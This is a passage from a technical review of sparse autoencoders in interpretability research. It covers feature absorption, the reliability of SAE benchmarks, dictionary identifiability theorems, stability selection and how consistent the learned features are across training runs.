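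By contrast, MP-SAE, which selects atoms by matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which forced the features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, every other design explained less variance, but MP-SAE explained more, even though its atoms and detection scores got worse. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error, and greater overlap gives matching pursuit more atoms that fit by chance at each step.

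This weakens some of the earlier evidence for iterative encoders, such as Vompa's comparison on Qwen and CLIP, which did not measure whether matching pursuit found better features.

Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK matching the true features best and Matryoshka worst. The two rankings are hard to compare because Korznikov and colleagues averaged over true features, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over matched pairs of latents and features, and their training settings also differed. The results from Korznikov and colleagues do support the claim that setting L0 too low is worse than setting it too high. All four designs matched the true features better with 100 active latents than with 20, though the true average was 34. TopK's average similarity rose from 0.644 to 0.825.

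### Errors built into the objective

Better training or more data would not necessarily fix these problems. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) finds that even the population objective, which is the loss averaged over unlimited data, can favour merging two features or splitting one.

A calculation with a single latent shows how an atom can merge two features. With an L1 penalty, a unit-norm atom d reduces the loss on activation x by ½(⟨d, x⟩ − λ)² if the inner product exceeds λ. Otherwise it leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose λ = 0.5 and there are two orthogonal features of strength 1, where each occurs alone with probability q and both occur together with probability p. An atom equal to one feature reduces the average loss by ½ · 0.25(p + q). Their normalised sum reduces it by ½(0.836p + 0.086q), which is a larger reduction if p exceeds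 about 0.28q. The merged atom can therefore reduce the loss more than either true feature even if the features usually occur apart.

With more latents, each choice also changes what is left for the others to explain. According to the paper, this can cause absorption and lead different training runs to different solutions.

*C²R* (2026) proves that a TopK limit, like an L1 penalty, favours splitting or absorption over the correct orthogonal features when both reconstruct equally well. Full absorption frees one of the k places for another feature. To counter this, the paper adds a training term that encourages each latent to be used consistently across inputs.

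*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a more optimistic result, that the best solutions correspond to the true features under certain conditions on the sparsity of the features, the number of latents and the activation function. The positive and negative results can both be right because they rest on different assumptions about the data and the SAE.

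### Finding a direction and finding when it is active

*Feature Recovery* also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering the pattern of inputs on which the feature is active. In general, an SAE can do either without the other, though researchers often treat them as one goal.

Absorption provides an example of each. The "starts with S" latent can have nearly the right atom and still be inactive on "short". The latent for "short" can be active on exactly the right tokens while its atom includes part of the S direction. Steering a model by adding an atom to its activations mainly requires the right direction, while using a latent to monitor for a concept requires the right activation pattern.

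*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scores directions and activations separately on SynthSAEBench. As L0 increased, the direction score stayed high, but for most designs the activation score peaked and then fell. This helps explain why a high L0 looks relatively harmless when researchers examine only the atoms. The extra latents mostly cause false alarms. The original benchmark study also reproduced the trade-off seen in the first-letter latents, with fewer misses but more false alarms at a higher L0.

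### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers who do not want to rely on reconstruction usually use SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Chanin checked SAEBench's main quality measures in several ways, including whether they agree with the known truth on synthetic data and whether they improve as an SAE trains.

Two of the scores, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, did badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. At the standard setting, its correlation with the direction score across 35 synthetic SAEs was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier and measures how much of the bias disappears when latents are removed. On this score, a perfect SAE,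 built from the true features and their exact activations, ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, both scores also fell during training on Gemma 2 2B.

Probing was more trustworthy. When classifiers for single features used one latent, probing results correlated with the direction score at 0.70. But with 16 latents, classifier accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly every SAE, even though direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not validate automated descriptions or causal editing this way because those methods need real text or a real language model.

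Small design changes were even harder to evaluate. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, and could confidently distinguish the versions on only 7 of 34 metrics. Four of those seven measure reconstruction. Researchers comparing similar designs can therefore measure reconstruction precisely, but most of their other metrics are too noisy to show which design has better features.

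The noise also affects the comparison with random baselines. For one-latent probing, Chanin estimates that two single evaluations must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs of each, which reduces the noise, but did not find this difference significant either. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect differences of about 0.004 between single evaluations. Repeating the comparison with that version would give a much better idea of whether learned atoms help.

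## When the dictionary itself can be identified from data

A guarantee about selecting from the correct dictionary is of little use unless an SAE can learn that dictionary, which is possible only if the activations determine it. If two dictionaries reproduce every activation with equally sparse codes, no amount of text or computing power will reveal which one the model uses.

### Why the supports must vary

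Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a general uniqueness theorem in 2006. Suppose every activation is an exact combination of k atoms out of m, and the spark of the dictionary is greater than 2k. If the data include k + 1 sufficiently varied activations for every possible set of k atoms, then any dictionary of the same kind that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes has the same atoms, up to order and scale.

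The proof is mostly a counting argument. A support of k atoms spans only k dimensions. In general, k + 1 activations lie in a k-dimensional subspace only if they all come from the same true support. A support in another dictionary can therefore represent at most k + 1 activations, which is the number available from each true support. The two dictionaries have equally many supports, so each support in the other dictionary must represent exactly the k + 1 activations of one true support, and the two supports span the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces then identifies the individual atoms, as in the proof by Nelson and colleagues.

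The theorem requires 135 activations for 10 atoms and k = 2, but about 4 × 10¹¹⁰ for a typical SAE with 32,768 atoms and k = 32.

Hillar and Sommer showed in 2015 that randomly drawn codes are, with probability 1, varied enough to identify the dictionary. In 2019, Garfinkle and Hillar extended the results to noisy data and greatly reduced the number of supports required. For example, if the atoms are arranged in a circle, the m supports made of k neighbouring atoms are enough. But each of these supports must then have more than (k − 1) times as many activations as there are possible supports, to guarantee that k of those activations share a support in a rival dictionary.

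With unlimited data, the number of activations no longer matters, but the supports must still vary. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose two features with orthogonal directions v₁ and v₂ are active on exactly the same tokens, and the second is always half as strong as the first. If the first has strength z, together they contribute z(v₁ + ½v₂). A single feature with direction v₁ + ½v₂ could contribute the same vector on every token, so no method could separate the two.

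If their strengths vary separately, the activations spread over a plane, which shows that two atoms are needed but not which two. Let w₁ = 2v₁ − v₂ and w₂ = 2v₂ − v₁. Then

z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ = ⅓(2z₁ + z₂)w₁ + ⅓(z₁ + 2z₂)w₂.

The new coefficients are positive whenever the old ones are. Rescaled to length 1, w₁ and w₂ therefore reconstruct every token perfectly with the same number of active latents.

Choosing between the pairs requires an extra assumption. For instance, independent component analysis can find the right pair if the two strengths are statistically independent and not Gaussian. An L1 penalty favours the closest pair of atoms that can still produce all the activations. If both strengths always lie between 1 and 2, a pair closer together than v₁ and v₂ can produce them all, so the penalty selects the wrong atoms.

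In a large body of text, it is probably rare for two features to always occur together, but common for them to almost always do so. The few tokens where only one of the two occurs have little influence on training.

### From uniqueness to an algorithm

Even when a uniqueness theorem guarantees that only one dictionary is right, training may not find it. The training problem is not convex, so gradient descent can stop at a wrong dictionary.

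In 2015, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach proved that, with high probability, the L1-penalized dictionary learning objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even if the dictionary is overcomplete, the data are noisy and some observations are outliers. This is encouraging for a training run that starts near the true dictionary, but it does not cover a random start. Their model also assumes random supports and signs, which excludes the correlations that cause absorption.

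Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) and Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014) proved that particular algorithms find the dictionary in polynomial time. Spielman and colleagues' algorithm requires a square, invertible dictionary, which rules out superposition. Arora and colleagues allow more atoms than dimensions if the atoms have low coherence μ.

| Result | What it guarantees | Active features allowed | Activations needed |
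|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | a unique dictionary | fewer than half the spark | (k + 1) for every possible support |
| Gribonval and colleagues | a local minimum near the truth | inner products of an atom with any k others sum to at most ¼ | polynomial in the dictionary's size |
| Spielman and colleagues | an algorithm, for square dictionaries | order √d | order d² log² d |
| Arora and colleagues | an algorithm, for overcomplete dictionaries | order 1/(μ log d) | order (m/k)² log m |

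SAE training often uses billions of activations, which is more than enough to meet the algorithms' sample requirements when features are equally common. For 131,072 such atoms and k = 64, (m/k)² log m is about 50 million. Rare features would need more. The sparsity requirement is harder to meet. With random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the condition of Gribonval and colleagues allows two or three active features, and 1/(μ log d) is about 1.2. The theorems therefore don't guarantee recovery for an SAE with 64 active latents, although SAEs often recover synthetic dictionaries at much higher k than the theorems allow.

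### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the linear representation hypothesis and derive predictions that researchers can test without knowing the true features. Their postulate is that there is a dictionary A of M atoms and a nonnegative code z(x) with at most K active features such that the model's representation of every input x is exactly

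f(x) = Az(x).

The atoms must also satisfy the lower restricted isometry bound for codes with up to 2K active features, which makes each code unique given the dictionary.

Their uniqueness theorem compares A with dictionaries of other sizes and sparsities, whereas the classical theorems consider only those with the same M and K. Their theorem assumes that every combination of K features occurs in the inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Under that assumption, no exact dictionary can use fewer than K active features per input, and any exact dictionary with fewer atoms must use at least 2K active features on some input.

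To prove the second part, Peng and colleagues link each true atom to the rival atoms needed to build it. Any set of 2K or fewer true atoms is linearly independent, so it links to at least as many rival atoms as it contains. If the rival used fewer than 2K active features, any set of K true atoms would link to at most 2K − 1 rival atoms. A new combinatorial lemma shows that, under these two conditions, every true atom can be paired with a different rival atom, so the rival dictionary cannot be smaller than the true one.

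For almost all choices of atom directions, a smaller dictionary needs far more active features. With M′ atoms instead of M, it needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M active features on some input. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer atoms would need more than 300 on some input.

### The recovery principle

Real SAEs are probably smaller than the true dictionary and reconstruct imperfectly. In this case, the recovery principle predicts that a small SAE learns the most common true features, and that larger SAEs keep these and add rarer ones.

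Let pᵢ be the proportion of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these proportions over all features outside the m most common. The theorem states that a dictionary of m atoms recovers the direction and activation pattern of every feature with

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C doesn't depend on m or M. It assumes that the dictionary's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, that the SAE's sparsity equals the true K, and that every input has exactly K active features. For any two features, the first must also occur without the second in at least a fixed share of its occurrences. Finally, the strengths must have a joint probability density that is neither too high nor too low anywhere between 0 and 1.

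The proof first shows that if the SAE accurately reconstructs all activations from one true support, some learned support must span nearly the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces then isolates individual atoms, much as in the classical argument. Peng and colleagues verified their theoretical results in Lean.

The guarantee is weak in practice. T(m) is the average number of active features per input that fall outside the m most common. Since no pᵢ can exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing unless this average is below 1/C. At K = 32, the constants in the proof make C greater than 10³⁰⁰⁰ even for the best possible atoms, so a dictionary would have to miss, on average, fewer than one active feature per 10³⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

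The rate is slow even if we ignore the constant. When feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, the theorem guarantees a number of features proportional to m^(1 − 1/α). With α = 2, that number is about 362 times the constant for an SAE with 131,072 latents. Word frequencies have an exponent close to 1, where the guarantee disappears.

Simulated SAEs did much better than the theorem guarantees. The data had 8 active features out of 4,096 in 512 dimensions, with an exponent of 1.6. At each SAE size, about 94% to 96% of latents had a counterpart with a similar activation pattern in every larger SAE. This problem is easy by the Lasso standard, which has a threshold of 28 active features for random atoms at this size. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect latents to recur in larger SAEs, but the evidence that they do has to come from experiments.

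### Hierarchies and feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent from a smaller one. Peng and colleagues predict that the broad latent eventually returns as SAEs grow. Many researchers have instead concluded that latents only become more specific, which would leave no natural stopping point.

Their explanation uses three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog", where "pet" is always active with one of the others. An SAE with one latent for these features learns mostly the "pet" direction, with a little "cat" and "dog" mixed in, and the latent is active whenever any of the three features is. With two latents, it learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", so no latent is active for both cats and dogs. With three latents, it can learn each feature separately.

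A version of the recovery principle covers such hierarchies. It assumes families of one parent and two children, where the parent always occurs with exactly one child. For sufficiently common families, the SAE recovers the activation patterns of all three features. It can't fully recover the directions, because for a parent direction a₁, a child direction a₂ and any λ ≥ 0,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

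Both codes are active on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs.

Absorption corresponds to a negative λ, which works only if the parent is always strong enough to keep its latent nonnegative. The theorem's assumption that a weak parent sometimes occurs with a strong child rules absorption out. In the "short" example of Chanin and colleagues, "starts with S" is presumably about equally strong on most words that begin with S. If so, the assumption fails and absorption can reconstruct perfectly.

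Fixed strengths also make the third latent in the pet family less useful. If every feature has strength 1 when active, the two mixed latents already reconstruct "cat" and "dog" inputs perfectly with one active latent each. Separate features would use two active latents per input without reducing the error, so widening the SAE would not by itself favor restoring the "pet" latent.

### Tests on two embedding models

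Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector, of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions respectively, for uses such as search. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, using larger k for larger SAEs, from 32 to 128.

An atom counted as persistent if a one-to-one matching paired it with an atom of cosine similarity at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of Gemini atoms and 69.4% of Nemotron atoms persisted through all five larger sizes. For comparison, a Gemini SAE of the same size trained from a different random start matched 87% of the atoms. When latents were matched by the correlation of their activations instead, 59.7% persisted for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

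| Latents | k | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

The last two columns show persistence when the smaller SAE was retrained with k = 128. The figure of about 70% is the highest in this table. At 32,768 latents, more than half of the atoms did not persist, even though there were only two larger SAEs left to match.

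Persistence is strong evidence that not every latent keeps splitting, but it is weaker evidence that the atoms are pure, because an equal mixture of two orthogonal features has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, just enough to count as a match. The Gemini SAEs contain similar mixtures. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the best latent for words starting with "as" had an atom of roughly 0.79 times the later "as" atom plus 0.36 times the later "a" atom. Another latent, in the SAE with 4,096 latents, responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films.

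More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries with 16,384 or more latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. But common features appear in more training examples, so other theories would predict this too.

The next test compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five different selections of the data. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across pairs of SAEs, compared with at most 15%, and a median of 1%, for principal component analysis. Eight of the ten pairs of selections shared some data, which may have increased the matches. Principal component analysis is also a weak baseline, because components with similar variances can rotate freely when the data change slightly. Even so, random agreement in thousands of dimensions could not produce even the lowest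 SAE match rate.

Peng and colleagues studied hierarchies of word prefixes, countries and continents, and species. At every level, the average score of the best single latent was highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. As predicted, some broad features disappeared and then returned as the SAEs grew. The Gemini latent for words starting with "a" caught 96% of words starting with "ab" at 512 latents, 24% at 2,048 and 95% at 131,072. The largest SAE also had a separate latent for "ab".

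But k rose from 32 to 128 over that range, and the dip and recovery disappeared when the smaller SAEs also used k = 128. Peng and colleagues conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from setting k too low. The experiment is therefore evidence that an SAE can learn parents and children together, but only weak evidence that width alone brings lost parents back.

### From embeddings to the layers of a generative model

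Training rewards an embedding model for placing related texts close together, which should favour features such as "jazz" or "cheese". The token activations of a generative model also carry grammar, position and intermediate results that later layers use, and nobody knows whether this information forms equally clean features.

Generative models may share some features with Gemini and Nemotron. Nemotron is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model, so those two may share many. Different companies trained Gemini and Nemotron, yet their largest SAEs had about 11,000 pairs of latents (8% of each dictionary) whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. These shared features probably reflect regularities in text that a generative model could also use.

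Existing results on generative models are less favourable. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, although their SAEs had at most about 65,000 latents. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has a cluster of similar atoms for places in San Francisco, whereas a smaller dictionary had a broader San Francisco feature. Peng and colleagues attribute this to too strong a sparsity penalty. In their Gemini SAEs, the median cosine similarity between atoms for "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 to 0.008 as the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 latents, but k also doubled.

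Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test. A useful test would vary width and k separately on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and compare the results with Nemotron's. Until someone shows similar persistence in residual streams, the 70% figure should not serve as an estimate for language model SAEs.

### When features are not sparse enough

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar starting point. In their model, features are independent, and each is zero with probability S. The SAE has no biases and uses one matrix for both encoder and decoder. They state that the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss when they are arranged in opposed pairs or regular polygons, but that the resulting codes are generally wrong unless S is close to 1.

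Suppose the three directions at 120° from the superposition example have true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Interference reduces the encoder's outputs to 0.3, 0 and 0, errors that Cui and colleagues call feature shrinking and feature vanishing. The missing contributions nearly cancel in the activation, so the squared error of the reconstruction is only 0.03, although the squared error of the code is 0.50.

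A better encoder would not solve this example, because the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) produces exactly the same activation as the true code and is sparser. The failure comes from having three active features in two dimensions, which violates the conditions for a unique code. The postulate of Peng and colleagues excludes such cases, so the two papers don't contradict each other here.

A more basic problem with the theorem about the minimum is that its loss has no sparsity penalty. A ReLU SAE with at least 2d latents can copy any input perfectly, with one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. In the 120° example, four latents copy the input with zero error, while the true directions leave some error. The theorem as stated for ReLU therefore can't hold for polygons. The result for extremely sparse features assumes that no two directions have a positive inner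 product. At most 2d such directions fit in d dimensions, but the Llama dictionaries of Chaudhry and colleagues have 32 atoms per dimension.

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error by coordinate, with lower weights where many features interfere. They can't observe this interference, so they use variance as a rough guide, giving more weight to higher-variance dimensions. In synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the weighted SAE recovered the true code better when features were not very sparse.

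On Pythia-160M, with k = 32, weighting raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points over the 12 layers, with gains ranging from 0.8 to 6.9. This is a useful improvement for a simple change, but it is not good evidence of recovering true features, because the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues did almost as well as trained ones on this kind of test.

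### A training method with a recovery proof

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) changes the training algorithm by giving each latent a target for how often it should be active. The algorithm lowers the bias of a latent that is active too often and raises the bias of one that is almost never active. Training adjusts the other parameters only to improve reconstruction, which avoids L1 shrinkage.

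One paper on SAEs assumes that activations are exact nonnegative combinations of a few features, and defines identifiability more loosely than the classical theorems do. Its definition requires that any other exact factorisation of the data, with any number of atoms, contain the same features up to order, scale and a small error, though it may split a feature into several atoms. Under further conditions on the data, the paper's algorithm provably recovers all the features. The proof relies on the SAE being wide enough that some latents start in a good position, and on the inputs to the latents being approximately Gaussian.

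The proof covers a version with one target frequency for all latents. For language models, Chen and colleagues recommend a version with about ten groups of latents, whose targets range from 10% to 0.1% of tokens. They tested both on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using SAEs with about 66,000 latents. The grouped version reconstructed about as well as TopK at equal sparsity and consistently better than the single-target version. It also gave more reproducible atoms than TopK, though an L1 penalty gave even more reproducible atoms in three of four comparisons.

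A TopK SAE needed about 300 active latents in 1,536 dimensions to match the grouped version's reconstruction. The Lasso could recover at most 66 active features from a random dictionary of this size, so codes on individual tokens may be unreliable even if the atoms are right.

### Which assumptions researchers can check

| | Peng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
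| Noise | none in the true model | none | none |
| Which features occur together | for uniqueness, every combination of K; for recovery, any two must sometimes occur apart, or follow a simple hierarchy | independent | varied enough for identifiability |
| Directions | no combination of up to 2K atoms nearly cancels | opposed pairs or polygons, or no positive inner products | inputs to latents approximately Gaussian |
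| Number of active features | at most K, with the SAE's k equal to K for recovery | nearly always at most one | few per token |
| Conclusion | common features are recovered | codes are wrong unless features are extremely sparse | one algorithm recovers all features |

Some of these assumptions are clearly false for transformer activations. Features in text are not independent, and a dictionary with more than two atoms per dimension must contain some pairs of atoms with positive inner products. The assumption of exact reconstruction is harder to judge. Trained SAEs leave a substantial residual, but an exact sparse dictionary might still exist.

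Researchers can partly check the assumptions about feature frequencies and co-occurrence by counting how often each latent is active, estimating the power-law exponent, and measuring how often one latent occurs without another. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in their largest Gemini SAE in which a narrow latent was usually accompanied by a broader one. Strongly one-sided dependence is therefore common, and this is when the narrower feature's direction is ambiguous.

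These counts can't detect the worst case, though. If two features always occur together in the training data, the SAE may give them one latent, leaving no pair to count. A parent latent that is weak when its child is strong is also ambiguous. The strengths may vary as the recovery theorem assumes, or the child may have absorbed part of the parent.

More text of the same kind would not resolve either problem, but researchers can write texts that separate the features. For example, if a latent seems to represent both a company and its founder, they can run the model on passages that mention only one of them. Including enough of those activations in the training data would provide supports that the original data lacked. Researchers must first suspect which features have merged, so this method works better for checking a feature that matters to a particular claim than for certifying a whole dictionary.

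## Stability selection and agreement between training runs

Researchers can rarely check a selected variable against the truth, but they can check whether a method selects it again when the data change. Statisticians developed this check into stability selection, a procedure with a bound on the number of false selections. SAE researchers do something similar when they train several SAEs and count the latents that reappear.

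### Selecting on random halves of the data

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a method such as the Lasso on about 100 random halves of the data and keep every variable that the method selects in at least a fraction π of the runs. They suggest setting π between 0.6 and 0.9 and find that the exact value matters little.

Let p be the number of candidate variables, q the average number that the method selects on one half, and V the number of irrelevant variables kept at the end. Under two assumptions, and for π above ½, the expected value of V satisfies

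E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With 1,000 candidates, 50 selections per half and π = 0.9, the bound is 2,500/(0.8 × 1,000), or about 3 false variables. With π = 0.6, it is 12.5. With π = 0.9, selecting only 28 variables per half lowers the bound to about 1.

*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) introduced the variant for which the bound is easiest to derive. It repeatedly splits the data into two disjoint halves. For one variable and one split, let a be 1 if the method selects the variable on the first half and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for the second half. Since (1 − a)(1 − b) can't be negative, ab is at least a + b − 1. Averaging this over splits shows that a variable selected on a fraction π of the halves must be selected on both halves in at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the splits. If the variable's chance of selection on one half is r, its chance on both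 is r², because disjoint halves are independent. By Markov's inequality, the chance of keeping it is then at most r²/(2π − 1). If r is at most q/p for every irrelevant variable, summing over the irrelevant variables, of which there are at most p, gives the bound.

The two assumptions guarantee that r is at most q/p. The first is that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which in practice means that the method is equally likely to select any of them. The second is that the method does no worse than random guessing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider the second assumption harmless but concede that exchangeability is stronger than they would like. An irrelevant variable that closely resembles the true ones violates exchangeability.

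One test of stability selection used 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. The values of all but six genes were shuffled to create known noise. A Lasso tuned for prediction selected 14 shuffled genes. Under stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. A randomised Lasso, which multiplies each variable's penalty by a random factor in every run, ranked all six unshuffled genes ahead of the noise.

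Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised version can find the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails, if the true coefficients are large enough and small sets of columns are far from linearly dependent. A dictionary that contains an exact composite and its parts doesn't meet the second condition. In the earlier example, with activation v₁ + v₂ and composite atom c, suppose each atom's penalty is λ or 5λ with equal probability, and λ is very small. The Lasso then selects c in five of every eight runs on average, and the two true atoms in the other three. A selection threshold of 0.6 keeps only c, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps no atoms.

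Shah and Samworth avoid both assumptions by bounding the selection of variables whose selection probability on one half of the data is at most some value θ, whether or not those variables are relevant. The expected number of these variables that stability selection keeps is at most θ/(2π − 1) times the expected number selected on one half. With 1,000 candidates, 50 selections, θ = 0.05 and π = 0.6, the bound is a quarter of the expected number selected on one half. With 50 splits, it falls to about 13% if the share of splits that select a variable on both halves has a single-peaked distribution. Because the theorem covers only variables with selection probability at most θ, it gives no protection against a false variable that the method selects almost every time.

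### What carries over to dictionaries

Stability selection applies when a researcher wants to know which latents of a finished SAE explain a concept, because the candidates are fixed and the labelled examples can be split. *SeqMaestro* (2026) uses it this way for features of nucleotide sequences, with 50 pairs of halves. For an SAE with 32,768 latents and a threshold of π = 0.9, stability selection would keep at most one false latent on average if the underlying method selected 161 latents on each half and the assumptions held. Exchangeability is doubtful here too, since an irrelevant latent that overlaps with a relevant one is more likely to be selected than an unrelated one.

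In dictionary learning, by contrast, each run produces its own candidates, so p has no clear value. If p is the number of latents m, every run "selects" all m of them, so q also equals m. The bound is then m/(2π − 1), which is more than the number of latents in the dictionary.

Researchers usually treat latents from two runs as the same if their atoms have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In 512 dimensions, a random direction has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁶ of being that similar to a given atom, so chance matches are practically impossible. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this by randomly rotating one of two trained dictionaries, after which no pair reached 0.7.

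SAEs therefore easily satisfy the assumption of doing no worse than guessing, but this gives little reassurance, because their false latents aren't random guesses. The training objective can favour merged features, so every run may learn the same ones. The step from r to r² also fails in most published comparisons, because the runs share their training text and differ only in their initial weights.

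### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by atom, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

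Some unshared latents had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to fragments inside longer words.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs, and measure it by the average absolute similarity of optimally paired atoms, without a threshold. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M scored 0.80, while random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.15. More frequent latents were more consistent, with average similarity rising from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. Similar atoms also tended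 to have similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of paired latents' explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with an atom similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs in each lower range averaged 4.1 or less.

In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same criterion as Paulo and Belrose:

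| Model and SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Reconstruction needed far less data. On Gemma, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered only 0.7 percentage points less of the language model's performance than the reference did, but shared about 2% of their latents with it. This is direct evidence that SAEs with largely different latents can reconstruct about equally well.

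However, the design doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of data. If training used each activation once, in batches of 2,048, the smallest run took about 2,400 steps and the reference about 244,000. Ghosh and colleagues report a fixed number of steps, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The runs also seem to have started from the same random weights, because two of the three matched pairs they print as examples have the same index in both SAEs. A shared start would make matching easier. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs began from one seed, so comparisons among them have the same problem.

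### Why the figures differ so much

In the largest study of random seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent of one SAE has a match in the other 95.

| Study | Model | Latents | Criterion | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | encoder and atom match in one other run | 30% |
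| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | encoder and atom match in one other run | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average similarity of paired atoms | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | atom match in one other run, on average | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | atom match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | atom match in both other runs | 64% |
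| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | atom match in both other runs | 3% |

Part of the spread comes from differences in definition. The two GPT-2 rows describe the same SAEs but differ by 23 percentage points, because one requires a match in a single run and the other requires a match in nearly all of them. The figure of 0.80 is an average similarity rather than a share of latents. Combined with the number of pairs that Song and colleagues found in each similarity range, it implies that between roughly half and 83% of latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. The choice of threshold also has a large effect. For Qwen3-8B at 50 million tokens, Ghosh and colleagues found that 73% of BatchTopK latents were shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. The pairing method matters little, since one-to-one pairing gives almost the same matches as taking each latent's nearest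 neighbour.

The SAEs also differ. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and at higher k, and more overlap after longer training. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so their 0.80 is achievable but not typical. The collapse at k = 256 in Lim and colleagues' experiment is partly a training failure, since only 21% of the latents were active often enough to study. Even among these, only about 16% were stable.

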